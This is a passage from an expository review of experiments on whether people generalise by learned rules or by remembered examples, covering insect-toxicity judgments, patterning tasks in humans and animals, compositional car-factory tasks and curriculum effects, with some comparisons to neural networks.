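The sixteen possible insects have toxicity values from 50 to 60, and those above 55 are dangerous. Participants had to work out the weights themselves over 220 trials, in which they saw an insect, estimated its toxicity and then learned the true value. A wrong answer in the test may therefore mean that a participant never discovered the weights, which is different from failing to apply a taught rule.

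Participants practised on only eleven of the insects, with twenty trials for each. The researchers withheld the insect with all four cues, the insect with none, and three from the middle of the range. Each of the middle three had exactly the same toxicity as one of the practised insects, and for some participants the researchers swapped these three with their matches.

### Two predictions for the same insect

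Someone who has learned the weights can add 50 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 and answer 60 for the insect with all four cues, although no insect in practice exceeded 59. To predict what someone would do from memory, Juslin and colleagues adapted the context model. The estimate is an average of the remembered toxicities, in which each remembered insect a counts in proportion to its similarity to the new insect x:

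estimate = Σ s(x, a) · c(a) / Σ s(x, a).

An average of numbers between 51 and 59 can't be higher than 59 or lower than 51, whatever the similarities.

Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.1. Three practised insects differ from the all-cue insect in one feature, with toxicities of 59, 58 and 56. Four differ in two features (57, 55, 54 and 53) and four in three features (54, 53, 52 and 51). The weighted sum is 0.1 × 173 + 0.01 × 219 + 0.001 × 210 = 19.70, and the weights total 0.344, so the estimate is 57.3. The same calculation gives the other values in this table:

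| Cues present | In practice? | Answer from the weights | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | no | 60 | 57.3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | 59 | 58.3 |
| 1, 2 | yes | 57 | 56.7 |
| 1, 3, 4 | no | 57 | 53.8 |
| 2, 3, 4 | yes | 56 | 55.5 |
| 1, 3 | no | 56 | 55.0 |
| 2, 3 | yes | 55 | 55.0 |
| 1, 4 | no | 55 | 54.4 |
| 4 | yes | 51 | 51.6 |
| none | no | 50 | 52.7 |

The order of the first two rows matters more than the exact numbers. A person who adds up the cues with slightly wrong weights will not arrive at 60 but should still judge the insect with all the cues to be the most poisonous. A person who averages over memory will judge it less poisonous than the insect with the first three cues, because that insect has an exact match in memory.

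Two other habits could mislead a tester who looked only at the extreme insects. The instructions gave the range as 50 to 60, so a participant who knew only which value of each cue was dangerous could guess 60 without knowing any weights. Conversely, a participant who overlooked the fourth cue, which is worth a single point, would give each extreme insect the same answer as its neighbour in the table, which differs only in that cue. She would appear unable to go beyond the practised range even though she was adding up the other three cues correctly. The middle insects help because a participant who leaves out the fourth cue and starts from 50.5 to compensate is off by half a point on all six of them, which produces no gap between new and practised insects.

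Even a well-founded 60 excludes only averaging. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models don't average, so the highest practised value is no ceiling for them.

### Exact numbers and yes-or-no feedback

The 2002 experiment had 64 students. Half estimated each insect's toxicity and learned the exact number after each trial. The other half only judged whether the insect was dangerous and learned whether they were right.

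Exact numbers make the weights much easier to find. Someone who assumes that the cues add up needs only five suitable insects, because only the starting value and four weights are unknown. For example, the insect with only the fourth cue has a toxicity of 51, and the one with the third and fourth cues has 53, so the third cue adds 2. With yes-or-no feedback, even all sixteen insects would not determine the weights, because weights of 3.5, 3, 2 and 1.5 would place each insect above, at or below 55 just as the true weights do.

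People with yes-or-no feedback relied heavily on memory. In the middle of the range, their share of "dangerous" answers differed by 33 percentage points between new and practised insects of matching toxicity. Juslin and colleagues found signs of remembered insects in the answers of 81% of this group, against 63% of those who learned exact numbers. The difference, about six people, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). However, the 2003 paper reports the same shift, especially when the feedback included random variation, which makes remembered answers less useful because the same insect doesn't always have the same toxicity.

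On average, people who learned exact numbers judged the extreme insects to be no more extreme than the neighbouring insects they had practised on, and sometimes less so. These averages alone suggest that the group relied on memory, but the individual results were mixed. Juslin and colleagues fitted both models to each of the 32 people separately. The cue-weight model fitted 13 people better, and the model based on remembered insects fitted 11 better. Neither model explained more than 70% of the variation in the other eight people's answers. The researchers describe the 70% cut-off as somewhat arbitrary.

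Averaging across people can hide this split completely. Suppose the 13 people all use the exact weights and the 11 all average over memory as in the table. The group's mean answer is then 58.7 for both the new insect, which has all the cues, and the insect with the first three. The 13 people rate the new insect higher than the three-cue insect and the 11 rate it lower, but the equal means would suggest that people's judgements level off beyond the combinations they have seen. An average score on recombined items therefore can't show whether most people follow a rule partly or about half follow it fully. The tester has to check how each person ranks the items.

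People practised with either drawings or written descriptions, then took the test in both formats. They extrapolated less well in the format they had practised with, which Juslin and colleagues take as a sign that they were retrieving more from memory. Changing the format between practice and test may therefore make people seem to rely on rules more than they would in their usual surroundings.

### The question asked during practice

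Different feedback led people to learn different things from the same insects, and the question they have to answer can have a similar effect. Kattner, Cox and Green (2016) found this with 71 students in *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training Task*. The students learned four categories of drawn feathers, here called A, B, C and D, which in most groups differed in the angle of their branches. Three groups practised choosing between category names, such as "A or B?" or "B or D?", and one of these groups also had some three-way choices. A fourth group saw one name at a time and decided whether the feather belonged to that category. No group had to choose between B and C until the test.

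All four groups reached 93% to 96% correct during practice. In the test, accuracy dropped significantly in the three groups that had practised choosing, but not in the group that had judged one name at a time. Kattner and colleagues' explanation is that a student needs only one dividing line to tell B from D, but to decide whether a feather is a B, she needs to know where B begins and ends, which also separates B from C.

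The result is more convincing because the successful group had to switch from yes-or-no keys to a new response scale for the test, while two of the other groups already knew the scale. But the groups were small, with 11 to 28 students each. The test also used familiar kinds of feather and changed only the decision, so it did not test recombined items. Still, the result gives testers a reason to check what practice required, because a learner can fail on a new combination if the practice questions never called for the knowledge that the test needs.

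### When the cues multiply

People who learned exact toxicities could succeed by adding. Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson (2003), in *The Additive Judge*, asked what happens when they can't. They gave 80 students the same insects, but for some of the students the cues multiplied:

c = 51 + 0.0009875 · e^(4C₁ + 3C₂ + 2C₃ + C₄).

Under this rule, the effect of a cue depends strongly on the others, so the interaction contrast is far from zero. The fourth cue adds less than 0.01 to the toxicity when it occurs alone, but raises it from 59.00 to 72.75 when added to the first three.

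The researchers again withheld the all-cue insect. With a mismatch value of 0.1, averaging over remembered cases gives 54.3 for this insect and 57.5 for its practised neighbour. The students' average judgement was also significantly lower for the all-cue insect than for its neighbour. But with the additive rule, average judgements rose in a straight line up to the extremes. Karlsson and colleagues conclude that people can work out explicit cue weights only when the cues combine additively, and otherwise rely on remembered cases.

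Nobody came close to 72.75, but this is weak evidence for memory, because the paper describes instructions that set the range at 50 to 60. The case for memory therefore depends on the all-cue insect scoring below its neighbour, which a ceiling of 60 can't explain.

The stronger claim that people are unable to learn a multiplicative rule is also hard to support, because the students had little chance to see what the weaker cues did. Eight of the eleven practised insects had toxicities between 51.0 and 51.4, and the researchers added random error to the feedback. The experiment also doesn't show what people would do if someone explained a multiplicative rule to them.

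The overall errors are weak evidence about either rule. When nothing distracted the students, their root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) was 5.30 with the multiplicative rule and 2.55 with the additive one, only slightly better than the 5.40 and 2.74, approximately, that they would have scored by giving every insect the average toxicity. Individual students in the additive group were evidently much less accurate than the straight line through their averages suggests.

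People don't always rely on memory when adding up the cues fails. In *Non-linear Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks*, Olsson, Enkvist and Juslin (2005) used a rule under which toxicity was highest, at 60, for insects in the middle of the original scale and fell to 50 at both ends. In the first experiment, thirty students were given either this rule or the additive one. Those with the curved rule had an error of 3.02, compared with 3.30 for answering 57 every time. Neither model described their answers well. The exemplar model explained 49% of the variation in the average judgements, and the cue weights explained 24%. A poor score on new combinations may therefore mean that someone has learned almost nothing, which their scores on practised items will show.

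### Weights from a teacher

In one version of the insect task, people did receive the weights from another person. Olsson and Juslin (2002), in *Experience and Pseudo-Experience*, paired 40 students, with one in each pair as the teacher and the other as the pupil. The teacher learned the additive task from feedback and, after each of four practice blocks, wrote instructions for the pupil, who sat in another room and judged the insects without feedback. Both could earn more if the pupil did well.

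Fourteen of the twenty teachers wrote only rules, such as starting at 50 and adding a stated amount for each feature. The other six also described particular insets and their toxicities. By the end of practice, students were about as accurate as teachers. In the test, both groups judged the new middle insects less accurately than the practised ones and had some difficulty extrapolating beyond the practised range. Students who had received only rules showed the same effects.

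Olsson and Juslin propose that when students work out an answer from the rule, they also store the insect with that answer and later draw on it as if it were experience. They call this pseudo-experience. It resembles the influence of the practised animals in the twins experiments, except that here the stored answers would be the students' own.

Errors in the teachers' rules may be a simpler explanation for part of the result, because the researchers compared the students' judgements with the true toxicities and not with those rules. If a teacher missed the fourth cue and left it out, a student who followed the instructions perfectly would give the all-cue insect the same answer as its neighbour, and the measure of extrapolation would count this as an effect of memory. Teachers may also have adjusted their weights to fit the eleven insects they had practised, which would make their rules less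 accurate for the other five. Scoring each student against the rule she received would separate the teacher's errors from the student's.

### Whether rule learners stay rule learners

If some people follow weights and others rely on memory, a tester might hope to identify in advance which is which. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, looked for such types in 96 people recruited online. Each person did three tests of working memory and five tasks that separate rule users from people who rely on remembered items or surface features. The insect task was not among them, but in a similar task, people learned to predict one number from another on the lowest part of a V-shaped curve, then predicted values further up the arms. Of the 71 people who learned the practised part well enough, 28 extended a rule beyond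 it and 43 gave flat predictions.

People who used a rule in this task were more likely to use one when sorting pairs of shapes (r = 0.40) and strings of letters (r = 0.32). They were also more likely to match pictures by the roles of the things in them instead of their appearance (r = 0.31). The fifth task, in which cues reverse their meaning when they occur together, fitted this pattern poorly. In a statistical analysis, the strategy tasks and the memory tests fell on two separate dimensions that were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.03). Rule use therefore had little to do with working memory in this study, although Herzog and Goldwater note that some earlier studies found a link.

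This is reasonable evidence for a tendency, but not for two fixed types. The ten correlations between the strategy tasks average about 0.21, so a person's approach in one task is a poor guide to their approach in another, and finding out how someone judges insects requires testing them on insects.

The label "exemplar learner" may also cover people who looked for a rule and didn't find one. When Herzog and Goldwater asked 44 participants about the shapes task, 39 said they had looked for a rule, but only 22 of them had found one. The other 17 may have memorised the shapes because their search had failed, and explaining the rule might have helped them most.

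## Cues that mean the opposite when they occur together

In the additive version of the insect task, a cue that made one insect more poisonous made every insect more poisonous. Other cues predict the opposite outcome when they occur together. Suppose a patient has an allergic reaction after eating ice cream and another after eating jelly, but none after eating the two together. Psychologists call this negative patterning, in which A and B each predict an outcome but the pair AB predicts its absence. In positive patterning, neither C nor D predicts the outcome, but the pair CD does. The rule that a pair has the opposite outcome to its members covers both kinds.

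If we score a reaction as 1 and no reaction as 0, and assume that the patient is well when he eats nothing, the interaction contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 for negative patterning and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for positive patterning. Negative patterning is also a crossover, which no change of scale can remove. Jelly causes a reaction when the patient eats it alone but prevents one when he eats it with ice cream.

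### A new pair of foods

Shanks and Darby (1998), in *Feature-Based and Rule-Based Generalization in Human Associative Learning*, turned patterning into a test of rule use. People predicted which meals would make an imaginary patient, Mr X, ill. In the second of two experiments, they learned four complete problems, two of each kind, from which they could discover the rule. Nobody told them what it was. They also learned four incomplete problems, and the missing parts appeared for the first time in the test:

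| Learned in training | New in the test | Answer from resemblance | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I alone and J alone: reaction | I and J together | reaction | no reaction |
| M alone and N alone: no reaction | M and N together | no reaction | reaction |
| K and L together: no reaction | K alone, L alone | no reaction | reaction |
| O and P together: reaction | O alone, P alone | reaction | no reaction |

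Someone who adds up the cues expects I and J together to cause a reaction, since each does so alone, while someone who uses the rule expects none. For the withheld insects, predictions from the rule and from memory often differed by only a point or two of toxicity, but here they are opposite.

The test works only because training mixes the two kinds of problem. If every problem had been negative, people could have learned that meals of two foods are safe, and would then have given the rule's answer for I and J without knowing the rule. Maes, De Filippo and colleagues (2015), in *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, make this objection to an earlier experiment in which rats learned only negative patterning. In Shanks and Darby's training set, six of the twelve single foods and three of the six pairs caused a reaction, so the number of foods did not predict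 whether a meal would cause one.

People who did well in training followed the rule on the new meals, while those who did less well judged them by their resemblance to the training meals. Maes and colleagues conclude from this and later work that a group needs to reach at least 90% accuracy by the end of training before it reliably prefers the rule.

A learner can master the training meals without the rule. In many theories of associative learning, as in Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models, a pair can acquire its own value, separate from those of its members. The learner can then master "A yes, B yes, AB no" by giving AB a strongly negative value. But when I and J first appear together, that pair has no value yet, so the learner can use only the values of I and J. Psychologists who disagree about most of human learning therefore accept the rule's answer for I and J as evidence of something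 beyond simple association. A neural network that Verguts and Fias described in 2009 is a partial exception. Maes and colleagues explain that it can reproduce the rule's answers for new pairs but not for new single foods, so the tests with K, L, O and P are worth including.

### The same training score, different learning

Poor learners may go by resemblance only because they have not yet learned enough to notice a rule. Wills, Graham and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Concurrent Load on Feature- and Rule-based Generalization*, therefore compared people with similar scores. Thirty-two students did the allergy task, and half of them also had to remember six spoken digits on every trial. Only students who got at least 89% right in a training block went on to the test. Nine of the 16 students who had to remember digits did so, as did 13 of the 16 who did not. In the final block, these two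 groups averaged 94% and 93% correct, respectively.

Wills and colleagues scored students' answers about the new meals from −1 (always by resemblance) to +1 (always by the rule). Students with nothing else to remember averaged 0.65. Those remembering digits averaged −0.33, which was not reliably below zero. A second experiment with 148 students replicated the difference and indicated that remembering digits had its effect during training, not during the test. The extra task apparently kept students from finding the rule, rather than from using it once they had found it.

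Students with digits to remember also needed more practice, averaging 6.9 blocks compared with 4.2, so they saw each meal about fourteen times instead of eight. In the twins experiments, more practice with the same animals increased the influence of remembered items. But repetition is unlikely to explain a difference this large. In two later patterning experiments, the amount of practice people needed correlated only weakly with their use of the rule (−0.16 and −0.18, neither significant).

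Someone who knows the rule has much less to remember, because they can work out all eighteen training answers from three pairs that cause a reaction and two single foods, M and N, that don't.

### Rats, pigeons and people

Maes and colleagues gave the same kind of test to 24 rats, which pressed a lever for water while sounds played or lights changed. Over 27 days, the rats learned one negative and one positive patterning problem. Then twelve learned that two new signals, E and F, each meant water, and the other twelve learned that neither did. Finally, all the rats received E and F together. If they used the rule, the first group should have stopped pressing and the second should have started.

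Instead, rats for whom E and F had meant water pressed about 34 times more than the others in the first 30 seconds with the new pair. Maes and colleagues counted an animal as a rule user if its pressing for the pair differed from its pressing for E and F by at least one standard deviation in the rule's direction. None of the 24 rats met this criterion, but 26 of 48 people did in a matching experiment where they pressed a space bar for gold coins.

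The average for the 48 people was nevertheless more consistent with resemblance. Those who had earned coins with E and F pressed about 11 times more for the pair than those who had not. This may be partly because the criterion is lenient. It counts anyone who presses somewhat less for the pair than for its members, even though someone following the rule would expect the pair to earn nothing. Some of the 26 may have been hesitating between two answers. The leniency doesn't weaken the comparison with the rats, since none of the rats showed even that much hesitation.

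The pigeons had a harder task, with Chinese characters as cues and a choice between pecking left and right. They learned two complete problems and four incomplete ones. A pigeon that applied the rule would score above 50% on the new items, and one that relied on resemblance would score below 50%. All six pigeons that reached the test scored between 6% and 38%. Of 25 people who did the same task, 16 scored above 50%.

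This comparison is less convincing than the one with rats, because the pigeons had learned less. They got 63% to 81% of the familiar items right, and people who learn badly also go by resemblance. Maes and colleagues list every participant's scores, so the pigeons can be compared with people who did about as well on the familiar items. Fourteen people scored within the pigeons' range, and six of them went by the rule, while none of the six pigeons did. If species made no difference, the chance that all six rule users in this group of twenty would be human is about 8%. The five people who got 88% or more of the familiar items right all went by the rule. Three of the 16 human rule users may have been guessing, since they scored 54% to 58% on the new items and no more than 62% on the familiar ones.

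The pigeons' training records are better evidence of what they had learned. In their first problem, one character meant one side and two characters meant the other, which is negative or positive patterning depending on how the sides are labelled. The second problem reversed the sides, and all seven pigeons then in the experiment scored below 50% in their first session on it, as they would if they had learned "two characters, peck right". People found the second problem easier than the first, and all of them reached the required score in a single block.

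Maes and colleagues don't conclude that rats and pigeons can't use rules. The opposites rule is hard even for students, and the animals saw only one or two examples of each kind of problem. In other research, pigeons learned to judge whether two pictures were the same only after training on many pictures.

### Who finds the rule

People differ so much on this test that several researchers have looked for traits that predict rule use. In *Working Memory Capacity and Generalization in Predictive Learning*, Wills, Barrasin and McLaren (2011) gave 42 adults the allergy task and a working memory test, then compared the top and bottom quarters on working memory. High scorers tended to follow the rule for new pairs, while low scorers tended to go by resemblance. For new single foods, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). High scorers also got about 90% of the familiar meals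 right in the test, compared with about 66% for low scorers, so the difference in rule use may come from how well they had learned the meals, regardless of how they learned them.

Maes, Vanderoost and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Difference Factors in the Learning and Transfer of Patterning Discriminations*, trained all of their 60 participants to at least 89% accuracy before the test. Baetu, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Fluid Abilities and Rule Learning*, gave 74 students a fixed amount of training and only one second for each answer. The correlations with rule use on the new items were:

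| Trait | Maes and colleagues, 60 people | Baetu and colleagues, 74 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the end of training | 0.34 | not reported |
| Reasoning | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Speed on simple paper tasks | not tested | 0.48 |
| Working memory | not tested | 0.11 |
| Spatial ability | not tested | 0.25 |
| Interest in how systems work | 0.06 | not tested |
| Attention to wholes over details | 0.10 | not tested |

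Reasoning ability probably helps a little, but neither study shows that it helps people use the rule once they have learned the training items. In the 2017 study, the data were about equally likely with and without a link (a Bayes factor of 1.05). In the 2018 study, the link was no longer significant once Baetu and colleagues accounted for training performance. The evidence for working memory is even weaker. Baetu and colleagues repeated the comparison of top and bottom quarters on their own data and found no effect, and Herzog and Goldwater found a near-zero relation between memory and rule use.

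The strong result for speed probably reflects the one-second limit. With so little time, students went mainly by resemblance, giving the rule's answer to 30% of new pairs in the first phase and 42% in the second. Many had also learned little. On a scale from 0 (unable to tell the training items apart) to 1 (perfect performance), they averaged 0.18 and 0.34. Baetu and colleagues cite an experiment by Cobos and colleagues in which people followed the rule when giving unhurried ratings but tended to go by resemblance when responding fast. A test with a short deadline may therefore measure how quickly people can apply a rule rather than whether they know it.

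Even among the well-trained participants in the 2017 study, few used one method throughout. Eight of the 60 gave the rule's answer every time, and four never did. Maes and colleagues classed 37 people as rule users because they scored above 50%, but each score was based on twelve answers, and someone who guessed every time would have a 42% chance of scoring that high.

In the same study, accuracy jumped from 77% in the second-to-last training block to 93% in the last, which Maes and colleagues tentatively interpret as people grasping the whole pattern at once. But training stopped as soon as someone reached 89%, so the last block had to be better than the one before it. The jump was also about the same in people who later went by resemblance, and they are very unlikely to have improved by discovering the rule.

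Faster learning of a second set of problems is not good evidence of rule use either. In another experiment by Baetu and colleagues, 73 students learned that AB and CD led to an outcome while AD and CB did not. Each cue occurs equally often with and without the outcome, and no simple rule like "opposites" covers the four pairs. Students still scored higher on a second set of this kind (0.40) than on the first (0.22). They may have learned to pay attention to pairs, which helps with any such problem when feedback is available but doesn't tell them the answer for a new pair.

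### When one step changes what the next can act on

People do much better with some other interactions. Zhou, Lake and Williams (2024), in *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines*, had 117 people work in an imaginary car factory, where each unit makes one change to a car if the car is suitable and otherwise leaves it alone. Participants watched nine cars go through each of three units, then predicted what single units would do to further cars, and got 95.4% right. They then predicted, without feedback, the result of sending a car through two units in a row, which they had never seen.

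Suppose one unit adds a window to a car without one, another paints any window green, and a third removes windows. The order of the units then matters in four ways, which linguists had already named in their work on the ordering of rules in language:

| Order of units | Name | Result | Correct answers in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a window, then paint | feeding | green window | 85.8% |
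| Paint, then add a window | counter-feeding | unpainted window | 86.3% |
| Remove the window, then paint | bleeding | no window | 86.3% |
| Paint, then remove the window | counter-bleeding | no window | 88.8% |

The four figures did not differ reliably, and overall accuracy was 86.8%. Linguists had predicted that some orders would be harder to learn than others, but Zhou and colleagues found no sign of this. The most common mistake was to apply only one of the two units or apply both in the wrong order.

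Errors on single units can explain most of the drop from 95.4%, without any special difficulty in combining units. Someone who gets each unit right 95.4% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get both right 91% of the time. Even 91% may be too high an estimate, because people had up to three attempts at each car in the single-unit test. Zhou and colleagues admitted only people who did well on a preliminary attention check, so the general public would probably score lower.

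A small Transformer, the type of neural network that underlies most language models, got 81.9% of a subset of the factory problems right, close to the 85.7% that people got. The network had first practised on 50,000 sets of problems, which included combinations of two units, but never the units in the test. It therefore already had a lot of practice at combining, as adults do from ordinary life.

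The factory task also gave people all the information they needed. The examples stayed available throughout the test and included unsuitable cars that came out unchanged. Anyone who had learned that the paint unit does nothing to a car without a window could work out what happens when another unit removes the window first. But knowing what ice cream and jelly each do alone is not enough to work out that the pair is harmless.

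### Interactions that the teacher left out

The difference matters whenever a teacher explains cues one at a time. Suppose the bank's trainer tells the clerk that an overseas account and a payment made at three in the morning are each warning signs. The trainer forgets to mention that payments with both signs are usually harmless in the bank's records, because they come from customers travelling in distant time zones. When such a payment turns up in the test, the clerk holds it and the tester marks her wrong.

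A clerk who holds the payment because of the explanation has made the best use of what she was told. A clerk who ignored the explanation and compared the payment with remembered ones would also hold it, so the error doesn't show which method a clerk used. It may show only that the explanation was incomplete. A correct answer would also be hard to interpret, because nothing in the explanation supports it. The clerk must have already known about travelling customers, or guessed.

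The tester can find the cause of the errors by adding the missing sentence to the explanation for half of the clerks. If those clerks stop making errors, the omission was the cause. If they don't, the tester can look for the cause in the clerks. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with patterning. Maes and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no research separating the ability to discover the opposites rule from the tendency to apply it. Telling some participants the rule would be a simple way to separate the two.

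Explanations can easily leave out interactions between cues because there are so many possible ones. Ten cues form 45 pairs, any of which could behave unexpectedly. One sentence is enough if a general rule covers the pairs, such as "a pair has the opposite outcome to its members" or "unless I say otherwise, count the signs". The students who learned that AB and CD led to an outcome while AD and CB did not had no such rule. A teacher would have to list the pairs, and testing students on a pair left off the list would mostly measure guessing.

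Another solution, based on the car factory example, is to explain when each cue counts. The trainer could say that a payment at three in the morning is a warning sign only if it is three in the morning where the customer is, and that an overseas account is a warning sign only if the customer is at home. The clerk could then work out what to do with a traveller's payment, even though the trainer never mentioned that combination.

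## Coloured shapes and places on a screen

Teaching with examples instead of explanations can also prepare people for combinations the teacher never mentions, but only if the examples determine the answers to those combinations. Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, tested how much the choice and order of practice examples matter.

People recruited online dragged a pirate to a treasure inside a circle on the screen. Their only clue was a coloured shape, such as a red crab. Five colours crossed with five shapes gave 25 cues. For some people, the 25 treasure locations formed a grid, so one feature (colour or shape) set the horizontal position and the other set the vertical position. For the rest, one feature set the distance from the centre and the other set the direction, an arrangement Dekker and colleagues call the polar mapping.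 Nobody explained either arrangement to the participants.

In each of 14 blocks, people saw nine of the cues with feedback and then the other sixteen without feedback. No two cues shared a place, so anyone who copied a remembered place in the test was wrong. Averaging remembered places, as the memory model did with the insects' toxicities, also gives wrong answers. For example, if someone has practised the middle row and the middle column of the grid, and the test cue belongs in the top left corner, the practised cue of the same colour is at the left end of the middle row and the one of the same shape is at the top of the middle column. The point midway between them is only halfway from the centre to the corner.

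Dekker and colleagues scored each person's test answers by comparing how well they fit aiming at the right place with a small random error versus picking any point in the circle at random. A positive score means that aiming fit better, and the researchers counted someone as a generaliser if their average test score over the last seven blocks was above zero. By then people had seen every test cue seven times without feedback, so the results reflect what they eventually worked out and not their first reaction to a new cue.

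Large errors lower this score sharply. The circle had a radius of 265 pixels. If the random error had a standard deviation of 20 pixels, for example, a perfect answer would add about 4.5 points and an answer 200 pixels away would subtract about 46, cancelling ten perfect answers. A few participants with large errors can therefore make a group's average negative even when most of the group generalised, so the number of participants who generalised is easier to interpret than the average score.

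### Rows, columns and diagonals

The first experiment varied which nine cues people practised. The "aligned" groups practised the middle row and the middle column, so they saw one shape in all five colours and one colour in all five shapes. The "misaligned" groups practised the two diagonals, on which colour and shape always change together. In the polar mapping, a ring and a spoke replaced the row and the column. A second experiment used a randomly chosen row and column, and varied only their order. The table shows how many people generalised, and how many did so among an equal number of simple neural networks trained on the same cues.

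| Practised cues | People, grid | People, polar | Networks, grid | Networks, polar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle row and column, one after the other | 47 of 63 or 64 | 49 of 58 | 0 of 63 | 0 of 58 |
| Two diagonals, one after the other | 21 of 61 | 39 of 56 | 24 of 61 | 0 of 56 |
| Random row and column, one after the other | 47 of 58 | 57 of 62 | 1 of 58 | 13 of 62 |
| Random row and column, shuffled | 36 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 14 of 60 |

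(The paper gives the size of the first group as 63 in one place and 64 in another.)

On the grid, about three quarters of the people who practised a row and a column generalised, compared with about a third of those who practised the diagonals. The difference was smaller with the polar mapping, where 84% of those who practised a ring and a spoke generalised, compared with 70% of the others. That difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), but the ring-and-spoke group's scores were significantly higher (p < 0.03).

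Some of the gap may come from differences in how well people learned the nine practised cues. Dekker and colleagues excluded 127 of their 605 participants for poor accuracy on those cues, but they set the cut-off separately for each group. If the diagonals were harder to learn, people who had learned less could stay in the diagonal group. In the patterning experiments, people who had learned the training items less well were less likely to follow the rule.

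### What nine examples can settle

Dekker and colleagues think that a row and a column help because people can concentrate on one feature at a time. A calculation not in their paper suggests another reason, which is that the diagonals determine less of the answer.

Take the horizontal position of the treasure, and assume only that colour and shape each make a contribution and that the contributions add up:

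x(i, j) = aᵢ + bⱼ for colour i and shape j.

Only nine of the ten numbers (five a's and five b's) are free, because adding a constant to every a and subtracting it from every b changes none of the positions. Each practised cue supplies one equation, so nine practised cues supply nine. The vertical position works the same way.

A full row and a full column fix all nine numbers. If they cross at colour 3 and shape 3, the position for any other cue is

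x(i, j) = x(i, 3) + x(3, j) − x(3, 3),

and people have practised all three cues on the right-hand side. The formula simply sets the interaction contrast to zero.

On the diagonals, colours 1 and 5 occur only with shapes 1 and 5, colours 2 and 4 only with shapes 2 and 4, and colour 3 only with shape 3. The nine cues therefore fall into three groups that share no colour or shape. The first group has four cues, but the fourth adds no information, because under an additive rule x(1,1) + x(5,5) must equal x(1,5) + x(5,1). The second group also gives three independent facts and the third gives one, making seven facts for nine unknowns. The two missing numbers would connect the groups. Since every test cue takes its colour from one group and its shape from another, an additive rule does not determine any of the sixteen answers.

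The learner can fill this gap by assuming that each feature controls one axis. If colour controls the horizontal position, for example, the learner only has to work out one horizontal position for each of the five colours, all of which appear on the diagonals. The learner can also tell which feature controls which axis, because a colour that belongs on the left stays there on both diagonals, while a shape that appears on the left on one diagonal appears on the right on the other. A single diagonal would not reveal this, as Russin, Pavlick and Frank point out in *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (2024).

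The people who generalised from the diagonals must have assumed something stronger than addition, since the examples alone could not have led them to the answer. Those who failed may have thought that colour and shape could both affect the horizontal position. They would then have had no way of knowing the answers, so their failure does not show that they memorised the nine cues.

Before running any experiment with two features and an additive rule, a tester can check for this problem by listing the colours in one column and the shapes in another, then drawing a line between each colour and shape that appear together during practice. If the lines connect all the colours and shapes into one group, the practised cues determine all the others. If the lines leave separate groups, any test cue that combines a colour from one group with a shape from another is undetermined. On the diagonals, the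 first two groups each contain one redundant cue, and replacing these two cues with ones that link all three groups would determine all the others.

Open answers can't fully explain the gap between the groups. Before the experiment, Dekker and colleagues asked people to arrange the 25 cues by similarity, and 266 of 476 laid them out in a grid. These people probably expected each feature to have its own axis, which would have been enough to solve the diagonals. They did better than others on the grid task, but they still benefited from practising a row and a column.

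### The order of practice

The second experiment used the same nine cues in both orders, so the examples gave the same information either way. People who saw the whole row and then the whole column, or the reverse, still did better on the grid than people who saw the cues shuffled (81% against 60%, p < 0.02). For the polar mapping, the figures were 92% and 80% (p = 0.06).

Shuffling the cues in a row and a column removes only part of the benefit of showing them in order. Of the 36 pairs among the nine cues, 20 share a colour or a shape, so two consecutive cues in a shuffled list have a 56% chance of differing in only one feature. Consecutive cues always differ in only one feature when the row and column are shown one after the other, and in both features when the diagonals are shown that way. People who practised a shuffled row and column generalised more often on the grid than those who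 practised the diagonals (60% against 34%). This comparison is across two experiments, but it suggests that the choice of cues matters as well as their order.

Keeping one feature constant is useful here because a colour means the same thing whatever the shape, but doing so can mislead people when a cue's meaning reverses. In *Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks* (2025), Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues taught people an either-but-not-both rule (XOR). Participants watched a cloud of dots that were mostly yellow or mostly blue and drifted mostly up or mostly down. They had to press one key for yellow dots moving up or blue dots moving down, and another key for the other two pairings.

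Four groups of 50 participants each trained in a different order, and every participant did 100 practice trials and 16 difficult test trials. For one group, the early trials mostly kept a feature constant, for example by showing yellow dots moving up or down, and the later trials mostly showed blue dots. Only 16% of this group scored above 65% in the test. Someone guessing every time would have about a 10% chance of doing so. The share was 40% when the pairings were mixed and their difficulty varied at random, and 60% when mixed pairings went gradually from easy to hard.

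The result makes sense because a single cue is enough within each part of the blocked order. The rule "up means the left key" always works while the dots are yellow and always fails once they are blue. In the last 20 practice trials, 63% of the blocked group scored above 65%, so their recent practice scores were a poor guide to their test performance. Strittmatter and colleagues found a more extreme version of this in 10,000 simulated networks. Nearly all of them scored above 65% at the end of blocked training, and none did in the test.

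All four pairings occurred in training, so this experiment tests the effect of order, not whether people can handle new combinations. A tester could not fairly withhold one pairing without explaining the rule, because the other three answers don't determine the fourth, as with negative patterning.

Training may also influence which rule people settle on. According to Dekker's 2021 thesis, *Training curricula and structured representations in human and machine learning*, the properties that training emphasised predicted the type of decision rule people used when they had to combine several cues. Two groups that are equally good at applying rules can therefore score differently on new combinations because their practice led them to different rules.

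### People who knew half the rule

A place on a screen reveals more about an error than a yes or no does. Someone who has learned what the colours mean but not the shapes will put the pirate in the right column at a random height. Dekker and colleagues looked for a period of such half-correct answers in each person's test data. A description that included one fitted 277 of the 478 people best, compared with 75 of 478 simulated people who went straight from guessing to knowing both features. (The paper gives 277 as 43% of participants, but it is 58%, and the reported test statistic matches 58%.)

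Many people therefore learned one feature before the other. An all-or-nothing score would have marked them as failing, even though they were applying one part of the rule correctly to cues they had never had feedback on. Among the people who generalised, scores on the nine practised cues and on the new cues improved at about the same rate, so there was no sign that they memorised the practised cues first and discovered the rule later.

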